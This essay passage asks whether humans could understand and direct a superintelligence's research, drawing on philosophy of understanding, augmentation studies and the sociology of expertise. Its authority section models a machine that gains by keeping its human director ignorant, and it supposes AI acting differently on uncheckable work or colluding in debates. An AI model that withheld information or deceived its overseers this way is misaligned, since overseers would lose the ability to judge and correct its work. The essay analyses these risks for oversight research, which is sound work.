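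Mathematicians accept the proof of the four-colour theorem even though nobody has read it in full, but this doesn't show that there are proofs nobody could understand. They understand the plan of the proof, and the cases they haven't read are all of the same kind. The physicists with the gravitational-wave detectors, by contrast, could check any calculation but couldn't find the plan.

Computer simulations are often epistemically opaque in Humphreys's sense, because a computer carries out far more steps than anyone could examine. In an early example, at Los Alamos in the 1950s, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou simulated a vibrating string. They expected its energy to spread among many patterns of vibration, but nearly all of it returned to the pattern in which it had started. There was no explanation until 1965, when Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal gave one in terms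 of waves that keep their shape when they collide.

So people can understand a simulation's result even if they can't follow the simulation itself. They could understand the string without following every multiplication because a simpler idea explained it. A superintelligence's simulations would not pose a new kind of difficulty as long as people could find such ideas, or the machine could find them and pass them on.

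### How much understanding is enough?

Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment. They think scientists would still want to know how it did so. They explain what the scientists would be missing with an account of understanding by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. On this account, people can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations.

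On one account, understanding is a skill in using a theory, and people can have it without following every step. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as molecules in motion can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. The physicist can see this without doing any arithmetic or knowing about any particular molecule.

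Krenn's group used this idea to design Theseus, a program that represents quantum-optics experiments as graphs. The researchers used it to solve a problem about producing entanglement, a quantum link between particles, for the simplest quantum systems. They recognised at once why the solution worked and extended it to more complicated systems. By de Regt's standard, they understood the solution even though the program had found it.

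The same standard allows for partial understanding. Someone who knows only the simple picture of a gas can predict what happens in a bicycle pump, but would not expect the gas to turn into a liquid when it gets cold enough. A doctor with a similar grasp of a superintelligence's theory of ageing might use it well on ordinary patients and badly on unusual ones. This could be enough to treat people if the doctor knew where the simple version stopped working. The superintelligence might have to tell the doctor, since working that out could require the full theory.

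Intelligibility also depends on the scientists' skills. Gravity acting across empty space became intelligible to physicists who learned to work with it, and a machine's theory might too. But practice may not make every theory intelligible. Krenn and Champion point out that people look for simple models because they have limited memory and speed, and that a machine with different resources could develop models beyond human abilities.

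De Regt's criterion does not require scientists to be human. Krenn and Champion want definitions of understanding that also apply to machines, so a machine's own understanding could count as a goal of science. A theory of consciousness that only machines could grasp would then be a scientific success, even if people learned only its predictions from it.

It would be hard to tell whether a machine had such understanding. The phrase "without performing exact calculations" is hard to apply to a computer, so Krenn and Champion turned the criterion into a test of teaching. A machine passes if it can teach a theory to people, but it could fail either because it didn't understand the theory or because people couldn't learn it. The machine could instead teach another machine, which people could then test on new cases whose answers they could check by experiment.

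Even if machines passed, many scientists might not accept a machine's understanding as a substitute for their own. Krenn and Champion ask what would motivate people to understand the universe once they had gone from active explorers to passive students. Someone who wanted a cure might not mind if only a machine knew why it worked, but someone who became a scientist to learn how the brain produces consciousness probably would mind.

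## How far could augmentation raise a human scientist?

If a theory would take longer than a career to learn, or is too strange for a human brain to understand, one response is to augment the scientist. AI tools already help people get results far beyond their own ability. Nobody has yet greatly improved a researcher's brain, although several companies are working on early versions of the technology to do this.

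### AI tools and the person who uses them

Alpöge and Claude proved in about six weeks what mathematicians had failed to prove in 167 years. If an augmented scientist is the system of person, tools and methods, as Engelbart thought, this was an enormous gain that required no surgery or waiting. But without Claude, Alpöge was presumably about as good a mathematician as before.

For many purposes, it doesn't matter if a scientist depends on a tool. Nobody judges astronomers by what they can see without a telescope. But it does matter when the scientist has to oversee a superintelligence, because the tool may be the system being overseen, and a scientist who can find its errors only by asking it can't check it very well.

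Researchers can test whether the person has improved by taking the tool away. The Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse than their classmates once they had to work alone, and newer experiments have mostly had similar results. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, and 191 of them had an AI assistant that gave the solution if they typed "answer?". Once that group lost the assistant, they did worse than the others and gave up more readily.

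*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several such studies. In trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's results at the time but lowered their later unaided results by about 0.42 standard deviations. This would put the average person who had help at about the 34th percentile of those who had none. The drop was largest among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In another study, by Shen and Tamkin, professional software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about it and didn't save a significant amount of time.

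One trial in the review found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, which raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later. The people who benefited had mainly asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

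A person who works with AI is also easy to overestimate. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) made AI help with logic puzzles cheaper for some participants than for others. People asked for help more often when it was cheap. Those who asked did worse after the help ended, and worse than their assisted results predicted. A laboratory that chose its overseers by their work with AI could overestimate them in the same way.

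We can learn little about established scientists from these experiments, because most of them studied people who were learning something new and tested them soon afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over eleven quarters. It links AI to less time spent on mathematics problems and less learning from them, but it had no randomly chosen control group. A mathematician with 30 years of experience may lose very little by using AI. The greater risk is to the next generation, who might never acquire the skills.

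### Brain implants

A brain implant records the activity of neurons, and software turns the signals into commands for a computer. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), Elon Musk's company Neuralink had implanted its device in 21 people by January 2026 and has opened trials in four countries. No health authority has approved the device for general use. The participants have paralysis or severe speech loss and want to use a computer or speak again.

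Engineers measure the speed of such a link in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A person without paralysis conveys 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse. Several Neuralink participants have reached this range by thought alone, and one of them passed 10 in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, a conversational speed.

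In October 2026 a participant who had lost the ability to speak used a Neuralink implant to give tasks to Grok, an AI agent that carried them out on a computer. Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company had tried this prototype with only one person and had published no data on its speed or accuracy. It could be life-changing for someone who can't speak, but a scientist who can speak would gain roughly what a voice assistant already offers.

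Musk's larger ambition is to make people "symbiotic with AI" by giving them a much faster link to it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) calls the idea behind this "the Musk illusion" and estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, whatever the person is doing. A very good typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

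Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a record holder who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits a second without having to make most of the moves. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's list includes higher rates, such as 39 for speech and up to 45 for reading, so their overall figure is accurate only to within a factor of about five. That uncertainty is small compared with the gap between these rates and the roughly one billion bits a second that the senses take in.

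By the same arithmetic, Neuralink's goal of 140 words a minute is about 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would do just as well. In *Think Fast*, the company Paradromics reports more than 200 bits a second for its device, but this is a preclinical benchmark of the hardware, and no one has expressed thoughts at that rate.

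Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why better hardware might make so little difference. More electrodes can record more neural activity, and software can decode more from it, but a decoded signal might be a word the person was only considering or an action they were about to cancel. The person must select and confirm it before it counts as something they have said, and extra electrodes don't make people decide faster.

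One reply is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports. This is a good objection to a claim about the whole nervous system, but it gives less hope to a scientist, whose work depends on deliberate thought. Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

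A better reply is that the figure measures a person's output, not how much thinking produced it. Henri Poincaré described how the solution to a mathematical problem came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he was not consciously working on it. He could have stated the idea in a few dozen bits, but his brain may have tried and rejected many others first. Jiang accepts that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist, and calls its size an empirical question. If it does, an implant might let a machine pick out promising ideas that the person would have discarded, though nobody has shown that this works.

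A scientist is probably limited more by the time it takes to learn than by the speed of the link. Communicating a choice of one project from a list of 1,024 takes only 10 bits, or about a second at Zheng and Meister's rate, but the scientist might need years to learn enough to choose well. An implant that enlarged working memory could help with that learning, but Neuralink's trials are for restoring movement and speech.

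### Embryo selection

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A company can read each embryo's DNA and add up thousands of small genetic effects into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. The parents can then implant the embryo with the highest score, without any change to its DNA.

The expected gain is the standard deviation of the embryos' scores multiplied by how many standard deviations above their average the best score is likely to be. Suppose a score explains 10 per cent of the variance in IQ in the population, and IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points.

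1. The embryos are siblings, and The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that siblings have only half the population's genetic variance. So the scores account for about 5 per cent of the variance in IQ.
2. The standard deviation of the scores among the embryos is therefore √0.05 × 15, or about 3.4 IQ points.
3. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.
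4. The expected gain is 1.54 × 3.4, or about 5 points.

A better predictor increases the gain. So do more embryos, but with strongly diminishing returns. The table's 19 per cent column matches the accuracy that the company Nucleus Genomics claims for its newest score. The last column uses the spread of 7.5 points that *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes. A perfect predictor would give this spread if genes accounted for half of the variance in IQ.

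| Embryos | 10% of variance | 19% of variance | Spread of 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

Nucleus advertises a larger number. Its founder said in September that the score could "optimize" an embryo's DNA for 14 IQ points, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). That is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who didn't use the score would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the gain is about 7 points. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated the gain at about 3 points.

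Even 7 points may be too high an estimate. An advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown that it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's committees concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. Many couples also get only two or three viable embryos from a cycle of treatment, according to Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026), and not every embryo survives storage and implantation. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that such losses would reduce the expected gain from about 3 points to less than 1, using the scores available in 2016.

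A gain of 5 IQ points would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 63rd percentile. Raising the average IQ of a million children from 100 to 105 would more than double the number scoring above 145, from about 1,350 to well over 3,000. A country that did this on a large scale might get noticeably more outstanding scientists, though IQ is only one of the things that make a good scientist. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

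The greater difficulty with embryo selection is the wait. A child from an embryo chosen today would be born in 2027 and probably not finish a doctorate before the 2050s. Embryo selection can do nothing for adults who are already scientists.

EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes a more powerful version that Shulman had proposed in 2009. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Each cycle would replace a human generation. In theory, this could raise a trait by several standard deviations before anyone was born. The main obstacle is turning stem cells into eggs and sperm reliably. The final embryos would still have to grow up, and they might be far outside the range of people on whom the scores were tested.

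### Gene editing

Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so parents would not be limited to the variants they carry. For intelligence, editing is much harder than selection. A polygenic score can use a marker that sits near the gene that matters, because people usually inherit the two together. An embryo selected for the marker will probably have the useful gene as well, but editing only the marker would have no effect on intelligence.

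Each edit would also add little. If the average useful edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits. If each edit carried a 1 per cent chance of a harmful mistake, only about 47 per cent of embryos would get through all 75 without one. A spokesman for Herasight, which sells genetic scores for embryos, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

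Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. But the edits would have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of neurons, and editing genes that affect intelligence by guiding the brain's early growth might do nothing in an adult.

### Whole-brain emulation

In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the main steps of emulating a brain: scanning it in enough detail, turning the scan into a model of how its neurons behave and connect, and running the model on a computer. If this worked, the program would think as the original person did.

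Emulation offers a far larger possible gain than the other routes. A scientist running 1,000 times faster could get through a 40-year career in about 15 days. A thousand copies could work on different problems, or one could pause for a century until an experiment finished. If Deutsch is right that people need only more speed and memory to understand anything, emulation could supply both. If he is wrong, an emulated scientist would work much faster but still get stuck on the same ideas.

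Nobody knows how long it would take to scan and model a human brain. Biologists published a wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but for decades they could not reproduce the worm's behaviour from it, partly because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is. In 2024 an international team published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. AI might greatly speed up the work, but an AI that could finish it quickly might itself be close to superintelligence.

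| Route | Possible gain | Time before a scientist benefits | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | Very large for the team, small or negative for the person alone | None | Scientists use them daily |
| Brain implants | Little for a healthy person so far | Unknown | Experimental trials with patients |
| Embryo selection | About 3 to 7 IQ points from ten embryos | 25 to 30 years | On sale, with disputed accuracy |
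| Iterated selection | Several standard deviations in theory | 25 to 30 years after it works | Key step missing |
| Gene editing | Large in theory | Decades for embryos, unknown for adults | A few edits at a time |
| Emulation | Thousands of times faster, with copies | Unknown | Maps of small animal brains |

### Should people augment researchers first?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers do not know how to choose an AI's goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one, so the first attempt would have to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares think that today's researchers are too poor at telling a plan that will work from one that only looks as if it will. They therefore call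 for an international halt to superintelligence development, and favour using the time to make some human researchers much more intelligent.

This requires less augmentation than it may seem to, because there would not yet be a superintelligence for the researchers to keep up with. They would have to solve one very hard problem and recognise when they had not solved it. People several standard deviations above today's best might manage that, while still being far less capable than the machine they eventually built.

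The most serious objection is that augmentation would take too long. In December 2026 AI can already prove theorems that generations of mathematicians failed to prove, and the first children of a selection programme would start work in the 2050s. Every country able to build a superintelligence would have to hold back until then. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why they want a treaty, and that a method that worked on adults would shorten the wait. But a treaty that held for 30 years would also give ordinary researchers 30 more years to work on the problem. Augmentation is worthwhile only if they would still not have solved it by then. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that they wouldn't have, but many other researchers doubt this.

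Augmentation could also be dangerous. A method that raised intelligence might damage judgement or mental health in ways that appeared only years later, and highly intelligent people can want terrible things. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that emulation research might first produce a brain-like AI that was not a faithful copy of anyone, which would bring forward the danger the halt was meant to prevent.

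Embryo selection also raises problems of consent and fairness. An embryo can't consent to being selected for alignment research, and the child might prefer a different career. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that polygenic scores work poorly for people underrepresented in the training data, so families of European ancestry would benefit most. Britain prohibits selecting embryos for cognitive traits, while regulation in the United States is looser. A programme for a few hundred researchers would be less unequal than a market open to any rich family, but someone would have to decide who could take part.

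### The dilemma of merging

Some people hope to avoid a contest between humans and superintelligence by merging the two, but merging seems not to help, whether the human or the AI does the thinking. Suppose a biologist has an implant containing an AI module, and together they produce a new theory of ageing. If the module did the thinking and the biologist's brain only received the result, the theory would have been just as good without the brain, so the biologist was not a collaborator. If the brain did the thinking and the module only retrieved papers, the biologist is still far behind any superintelligence.

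The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered a possible way out of the dilemma in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains. By the same reasoning, a module that the biologist always carried and trusted would be part of the biologist. Its thinking would then be the biologist's own, which would remove the first half of the dilemma.

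Counting the module as part of the biologist doesn't change what each part contributes, though it may be the right account of who the biologist is. If the module would have found the same theory alone, the brain added nothing. A chess player who counted the engine as part of their own mind would still draw the games that the engine would have drawn alone. Otto also has an advantage over the biologist, because he wrote his notes and can read them, whereas the module might reason in ways that the rest of the biologist could not follow.

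A more promising reply is that the brain's part in the thinking may not be separable from the implant's. Suppose the implant let the biologist keep 100 ideas in mind at once instead of a handful. The brain would still notice which ideas belonged together, but it could not do so without the implant. Removing either part would make the theory worse, so the human would pass the test for a collaborator within the merged system. This kind of merging could make a person far more capable than today's scientists. The person might still have nothing to offer a separate superintelligence, which could also have a larger working memory and would not need to connect it to a brain.

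### Augmented people as go-betweens

An augmented scientist who couldn't improve a superintelligence's work might still understand enough of it to explain it to others. If the gap was too wide for one person, several could form a chain, each able to follow the one above and talk to the one below. Failures at each link would compound, as they do in the chains of AI judges that Engels and colleagues studied. If each of five people in the chain passed on 90 per cent of what mattered, only about 59 per cent would reach ordinary scientists.

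The ordinary scientists would also have to trust the go-betweens. They might have good reason to trust an augmented person more than the superintelligence, since someone who still aged and fell ill would want a safe medicine as much as anyone. An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would have less in common with them. But they could test any go-between's explanations the same way they would test a superintelligence's.

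Go-betweens would also need to want the job. Someone newly able to follow a superintelligence's physics might not want to spend the next decade explaining it to slower colleagues. The metahumans in Chiang's story could presumably have explained their discoveries, but they left ordinary scientists to work from translations.

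## Can someone direct research they do not understand?

Scientists already trust work they cannot check and lead projects they could not carry out themselves. They can do this partly because they know how to judge other people, but that skill may not apply to a superintelligence, which would not be a person.

### How scientists depend on one another

In 1983, 99 physicists published a paper on short-lived particles called charmed particles. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) uses this paper to show how little of a result any one scientist may be able to vouch for. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. The team split into five groups, which went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 events and found 47 that involved charmed particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that many of his co-authors would not know how the team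 had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it.

The philosopher Hardwig argues that people can have good reason to believe something without evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think someone else has the evidence. Otherwise hardly anyone in a modern society would have rational beliefs about medicine or physics. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A layperson may raise an objection, but only the experts can tell whether it is good, and the layperson may have to accept their answer even if the objection still seems right.

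Hardwig makes an exception when the layperson has reason to think that an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. These faults matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments and will discover the faults. So a layperson who trusts one physicist is relying on all the others who could have caught that physicist in a mistake.

### Talking about physics without doing it

A director has to decide what to do when experts disagree or ask for another year and another million dollars, so believing them is not enough. Sociologists have studied how people who have never done research in a field make such decisions about it.

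*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes interactional expertise, the ability to speak a field's language fluently without being able to practise it. Harry Collins acquired it by spending years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. After nearly a decade, he passed a test in which judges compared his written answers with a physicist's. The organisers banned mathematical questions and edited out clues in the writing style, which made the test easier.

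A better demonstration is an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a pair of gravitational-wave detectors with arms four kilometres long. Collins said the project needed more research on noise, which is any disturbance that could hide a wave. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough, and that arms 100 times longer would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up the laser light inside the detector. It had not, and the large detectors would need it. When Collins asked whether power recycling could introduce new noise, Barish said "Of course", though he expected only "technical" noise, which hard work could remove.

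Collins, a sociologist, had found a gap in the director's argument, but he had based his case on the views of Bob Spero, a LIGO scientist who disagreed with the project's leaders. Collins also could not tell whether the new noise would be serious. In *Expertise revisited II* (2016), Collins, Evans and Weinel accept that someone with only interactional expertise should often not have the power that goes with a professional scientist's responsibility.

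The heads of large projects usually also have what the sociologists call referred expertise, which is skill carried over from another field. The sociologists now divide it into two kinds. One is technical knowledge, such as a particle physicist's knowledge of detectors, which is useful only to someone who has also learned the new field's language. The other is skill in judging scientists. For example, an experienced manager knows that advocates of an approach tend to say that it is simple and that its rivals will never work, and knows when to discount these claims.

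A reviewer in Physics World thought the sociologists gave too little weight to referred expertise, which is experience from one field applied in another. To referee a paper on gravitational waves, the reviewer would prefer a physicist from another field to a sociologist who could talk like a specialist, because the physicist has done physics. LIGO's history supports this view, since the people who rescued it came from particle physics.

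### The newcomer who built LIGO

By 1994 LIGO was close to collapse. The National Science Foundation, which funded it, had told Congress not to give the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) $35 million for the project that year. Caltech made Barish director, and he brought in Gary Sanders, who had spent his career in particle physics, as project manager. In the Caltech Archives interview *Gary H. Sanders* (1998), Sanders calls himself a newcomer and a minor figure in LIGO's field, "even if I'm the builder of it".

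According to CERN Courier, LIGO had plenty of experts on interferometers, the instruments it used, but needed stronger engineering and project management. Sanders thought that Ronald Drever had probably contributed more of LIGO's techniques than any other single person, but that Drever could not stop improving a design and start building it. The engineers asked only that Sanders make a decision when they brought him something that was ready for one. Slides from LIGO describe the construction as run "like a bridge building project", with a fixed design and central control of spare funds.

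Sanders had just led a project much further from his own field. In 1994 he spent eight months in charge of 25 people, including doctors, physiologists and ethicists, who investigated the Los Alamos laboratory's part in wartime radiation experiments on humans. He said he knew nothing about biology. He later managed the Thirty Meter Telescope for nearly 17 years, according to Caltech's *Gary Sanders Retires from Managing Thirty Meter Telescope*.

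This is good evidence that people can manage research outside their own field, although the account is Sanders's own and dates from long before LIGO detected its first wave in 2015. It is weaker evidence that they can direct research they cannot understand. Sanders had a doctorate in physics, and he and Barish spent months on LIGO's costs, schedule and design before committing to it. Sanders also did not choose LIGO's aim. Kip Thorne, one of its founders, had been pursuing gravitational waves for about 25 years.

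Another reason Sanders took the job was that Caltech and the National Science Foundation wanted the same thing. His previous project was a detector for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993. He thought its backers had always had other agendas, and he had decided never again to join an experiment whose supporters were unlikely to keep agreeing.

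### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model that shows why shared aims matter so much to a boss who knows less than a subordinate. It distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often little real authority over what it does.

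Suppose a human has formal authority over a machine's research. The two can carry out one of several projects, which look alike until someone investigates them. At least one project is so bad that neither the human nor the machine would choose at random.

1. With probability E, the human learns what each project would achieve, and chooses the one with the highest value to the human, B.
2. If the human learns nothing, the machine may still have done so, with probability e. It then recommends the project it likes best, and the human approves it for lack of a better idea.
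3. With probability a, the machine's favourite is also the human's favourite and is worth B. Otherwise it is worth nothing to the human.
4. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing.

The human's expected payoff is therefore B × [E + (1 − E)ea], minus whatever it cost the human to investigate.

With a superintelligence, E would presumably be small and e close to one. If E is 0.05 and e is 0.99, the human approves the machine's recommendation about 94 per cent of the time without knowing whether it is a good one. The human makes the final decision on every project, but the machine has nearly all the real authority. The human gets about 0.90B if the two favour the same project 90 per cent of the time, but only about 0.24B if they do so 20 per cent of the time.

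The table gives the payoff for other values, with e still at 0.99 and before the cost of investigating.

| Chance that the human is informed | Favourites coincide 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24B | 0.52B | 0.90B |
| 25% | 0.40B | 0.62B | 0.92B |
| 50% | 0.60B | 0.75B | 0.95B |

The less a director's aims match the machine's, the more the director gains from understanding its work. A director who doesn't understand the work can still do well, but only if the machine shares their aims. Aghion and Tirole mention ways to bring a subordinate's aims closer to the boss's, such as careful recruitment, training, and rules that limit what the subordinate may do. Developers try to do much the same with AI, but they don't yet know how to do it reliably.

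It is optimistic to assume, as in the model, that a project the human would not have chosen is no worse than doing nothing. Suppose instead that such a project does the human an amount of harm L. Approving a recommendation blindly is then worthwhile only if aB is greater than (1 − a)L. If a is 0.9, the human should refuse whenever the harm from a bad project could be more than nine times the benefit of a good one. Blind approval might be worthwhile for a new painkiller but not for a self-spreading vaccine.

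Aghion and Tirole point out that a boss in this position can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate supplies information that rules out the harmful project. This works only if the boss can check the information, as people can with a Lean proof but not with a claim about what a vaccine will do in 20 years.

The human could also ask the machine for help in understanding the projects, but in the model a subordinate has a reason to refuse. Suppose the machine expects the human's favourite project to be worth a share β of what its own favourite would be worth to it. An informed human chooses the human's favourite, so the machine gets β. An uninformed human accepts the machine's favourite whenever the machine has found one, which gives the machine e on average. The machine therefore gains from informing the human only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.99, even a machine that expected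 the human's favourite to be worth 90 per cent as much as its own would do better to keep the human ignorant.

This calculation assumes a machine that cares only about which project goes ahead. Developers might be able to build one that also wants its director to understand, and so would explain itself willingly. But the director would again depend on the machine's aims.

### What does not carry over from human experts

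Hardwig's layperson can't follow the expert's reasoning but has other ways to decide whom to trust. Several of these would work badly with a superintelligence.

One is reputation. A patient who doubts a cardiologist can ask other doctors about that cardiologist's record, and a scientist who invents data can lose a career. A machine has no career to lose, though its owner can withdraw it. A record is also useful only if it belongs to the same expert, and AI companies release new models every few months, which might behave quite differently even under an old name. A machine's record also comes only from results that people can check, and the machine might behave differently on work they can't check if it could tell the two apart.

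Independent rivals are even harder to replace. If three experts are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in one case in 1,000. Three copies of a model with the same error rate might all be wrong in 100 cases in 1,000. Debate between AI systems is meant to provide a rival, but it fails if the two systems share a blind spot or an interest in deceiving the judge. In his argument with Barish, Collins could rely on Spero, a dissenter with his own experience and reasons for speaking up.

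Directors also know what motivates people. Hardwig's reasons for distrusting an expert are familiar human failings, such as self-interest, pride and loyalty to one's peers. Sanders had spent decades among physicists, so he could allow for those who oversold their ideas. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligences, or knows how to recognize when one is overselling. According to Collins and colleagues, gravitational-wave physicists judged one another's results partly by the experimenter's personality, university, nationality, history of failures and honesty in earlier joint work. Of these, only the history of failures clearly applies to a machine.

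Finally, someone who distrusts a human expert can learn the field. Hardwig doubted that he could learn enough mathematics to assess relativity, but other people can, and some do because they suspect the experts are wrong. If nobody could learn a superintelligence's field, skeptics could not assess its claims this way.

Interactional expertise offers some hope because it requires much less than the ability to do the research. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein said that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Collins replied that a lion cub capable of conversation could grow up among people and learn to talk about chairs as they do, even though its knees don't bend the right way to sit on one. Similarly, a person might learn to talk sensibly about research that no person could do.

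But people learn a field's language by talking with those who practise it, and Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise fades or becomes distorted without this contact. Superintelligences might have no reason to discuss their work with one another in words. They could hold conversations for a human's benefit, but the human would then learn a simplified language that nobody used for research. The lion cub example also assumes that the cub is capable of conversation, and it is unclear whether people would be capable of conversing with superintelligences about their research.

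### Will people keep choosing the questions?

In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, Borretti expects AI to surpass people in taste and intuition as well as in proof. Borretti predicts that a person who chooses the problems will eventually get worse results than one who gives the machine a proof checker, lets it choose the problems and pays the bill. Many people expect humans to keep telling machines what to investigate even if machines do all the research, which Borretti calls a way of coping. Borretti also expects companies that insist on having people understand the results to lose to those that don't.

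This is a strong argument about choosing promising problems, ones whose solutions are within reach and will lead to other results. Nothing suggests that people have reached the limit of this skill, and experienced scientists make large mistakes. Sanders turned down an experiment with his former supervisor, Samuel Ting, as "the same old thing", and it won Ting a Nobel Prize. Barish left Stanford's accelerator because he found the work boring, and that work also led to a Nobel Prize for others. TASTE suggests that current models are still poor judges of research proposals, but a superintelligence would presumably be better at this than people.

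The argument is much weaker for choosing goals. Whether a hospital should fund research on childhood leukaemia or dementia depends partly on facts, such as how many people have each disease and how likely the research is to succeed. It also depends on how much people value a long life for a few children compared with a few better years for many old people. More intelligence can supply the facts, but it doesn't make the machine's preference the right one. The value of knowledge depends partly on what people want to do with it and what they find interesting.

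Collins and colleagues draw a similar line between political framing, which sets the question and its priority, and technical formulation, which decides what expertise the question requires. They give the example of the Brent Spar, an oil installation that its owner wanted to sink at sea. After a public campaign, it was taken apart on land instead, although everyone in the technical debate eventually agreed that sinking it would have done less ecological damage. But some people objected to leaving such things in the sea as a matter of purity. Collins and colleagues consider this a legitimate political aim, provided nobody disguises it as a technical claim. A superintelligence could not refute this objection by predicting the ecological effects, however accurately.

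So people have a good reason to keep choosing the goals, but this may give them less control than it seems, partly because they can only ask for what they can imagine. In 1890 nobody could have told physicists to develop an X-ray machine, because nobody knew about X-rays until 1895. A superintelligence would know of many possible projects that people had never thought of, and would have to select which ones to show them. If it offered five out of 1,000, it would have rejected 995 before the human made a choice.

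Choosing a goal also leaves much of the research undecided. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive fallout contaminated sheep farms in Cumbria, in the north of England. Government scientists treated this as a problem of radioactive isotopes in soil and plants, and ignored what the farmers knew about managing sheep on those hills. Presumably everyone wanted the sheep to be safe to eat as soon as possible. But Collins and colleagues argue that the scientists should have studied sheep farming on radioactive pasture, a subject on which the farmers would have been experts too.

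Some decisions during research are also about goals. Suppose a human tells a superintelligence to develop a cancer drug, and it finds one that gives patients 14 more months with constant nausea and another that gives them 10 good months. If it picks one without asking, it makes a choice the human might have wanted to make, but if it asks about every such choice, the human will have thousands of questions to answer. A human director would therefore need a machine that can recognise which choices people would want to make themselves.

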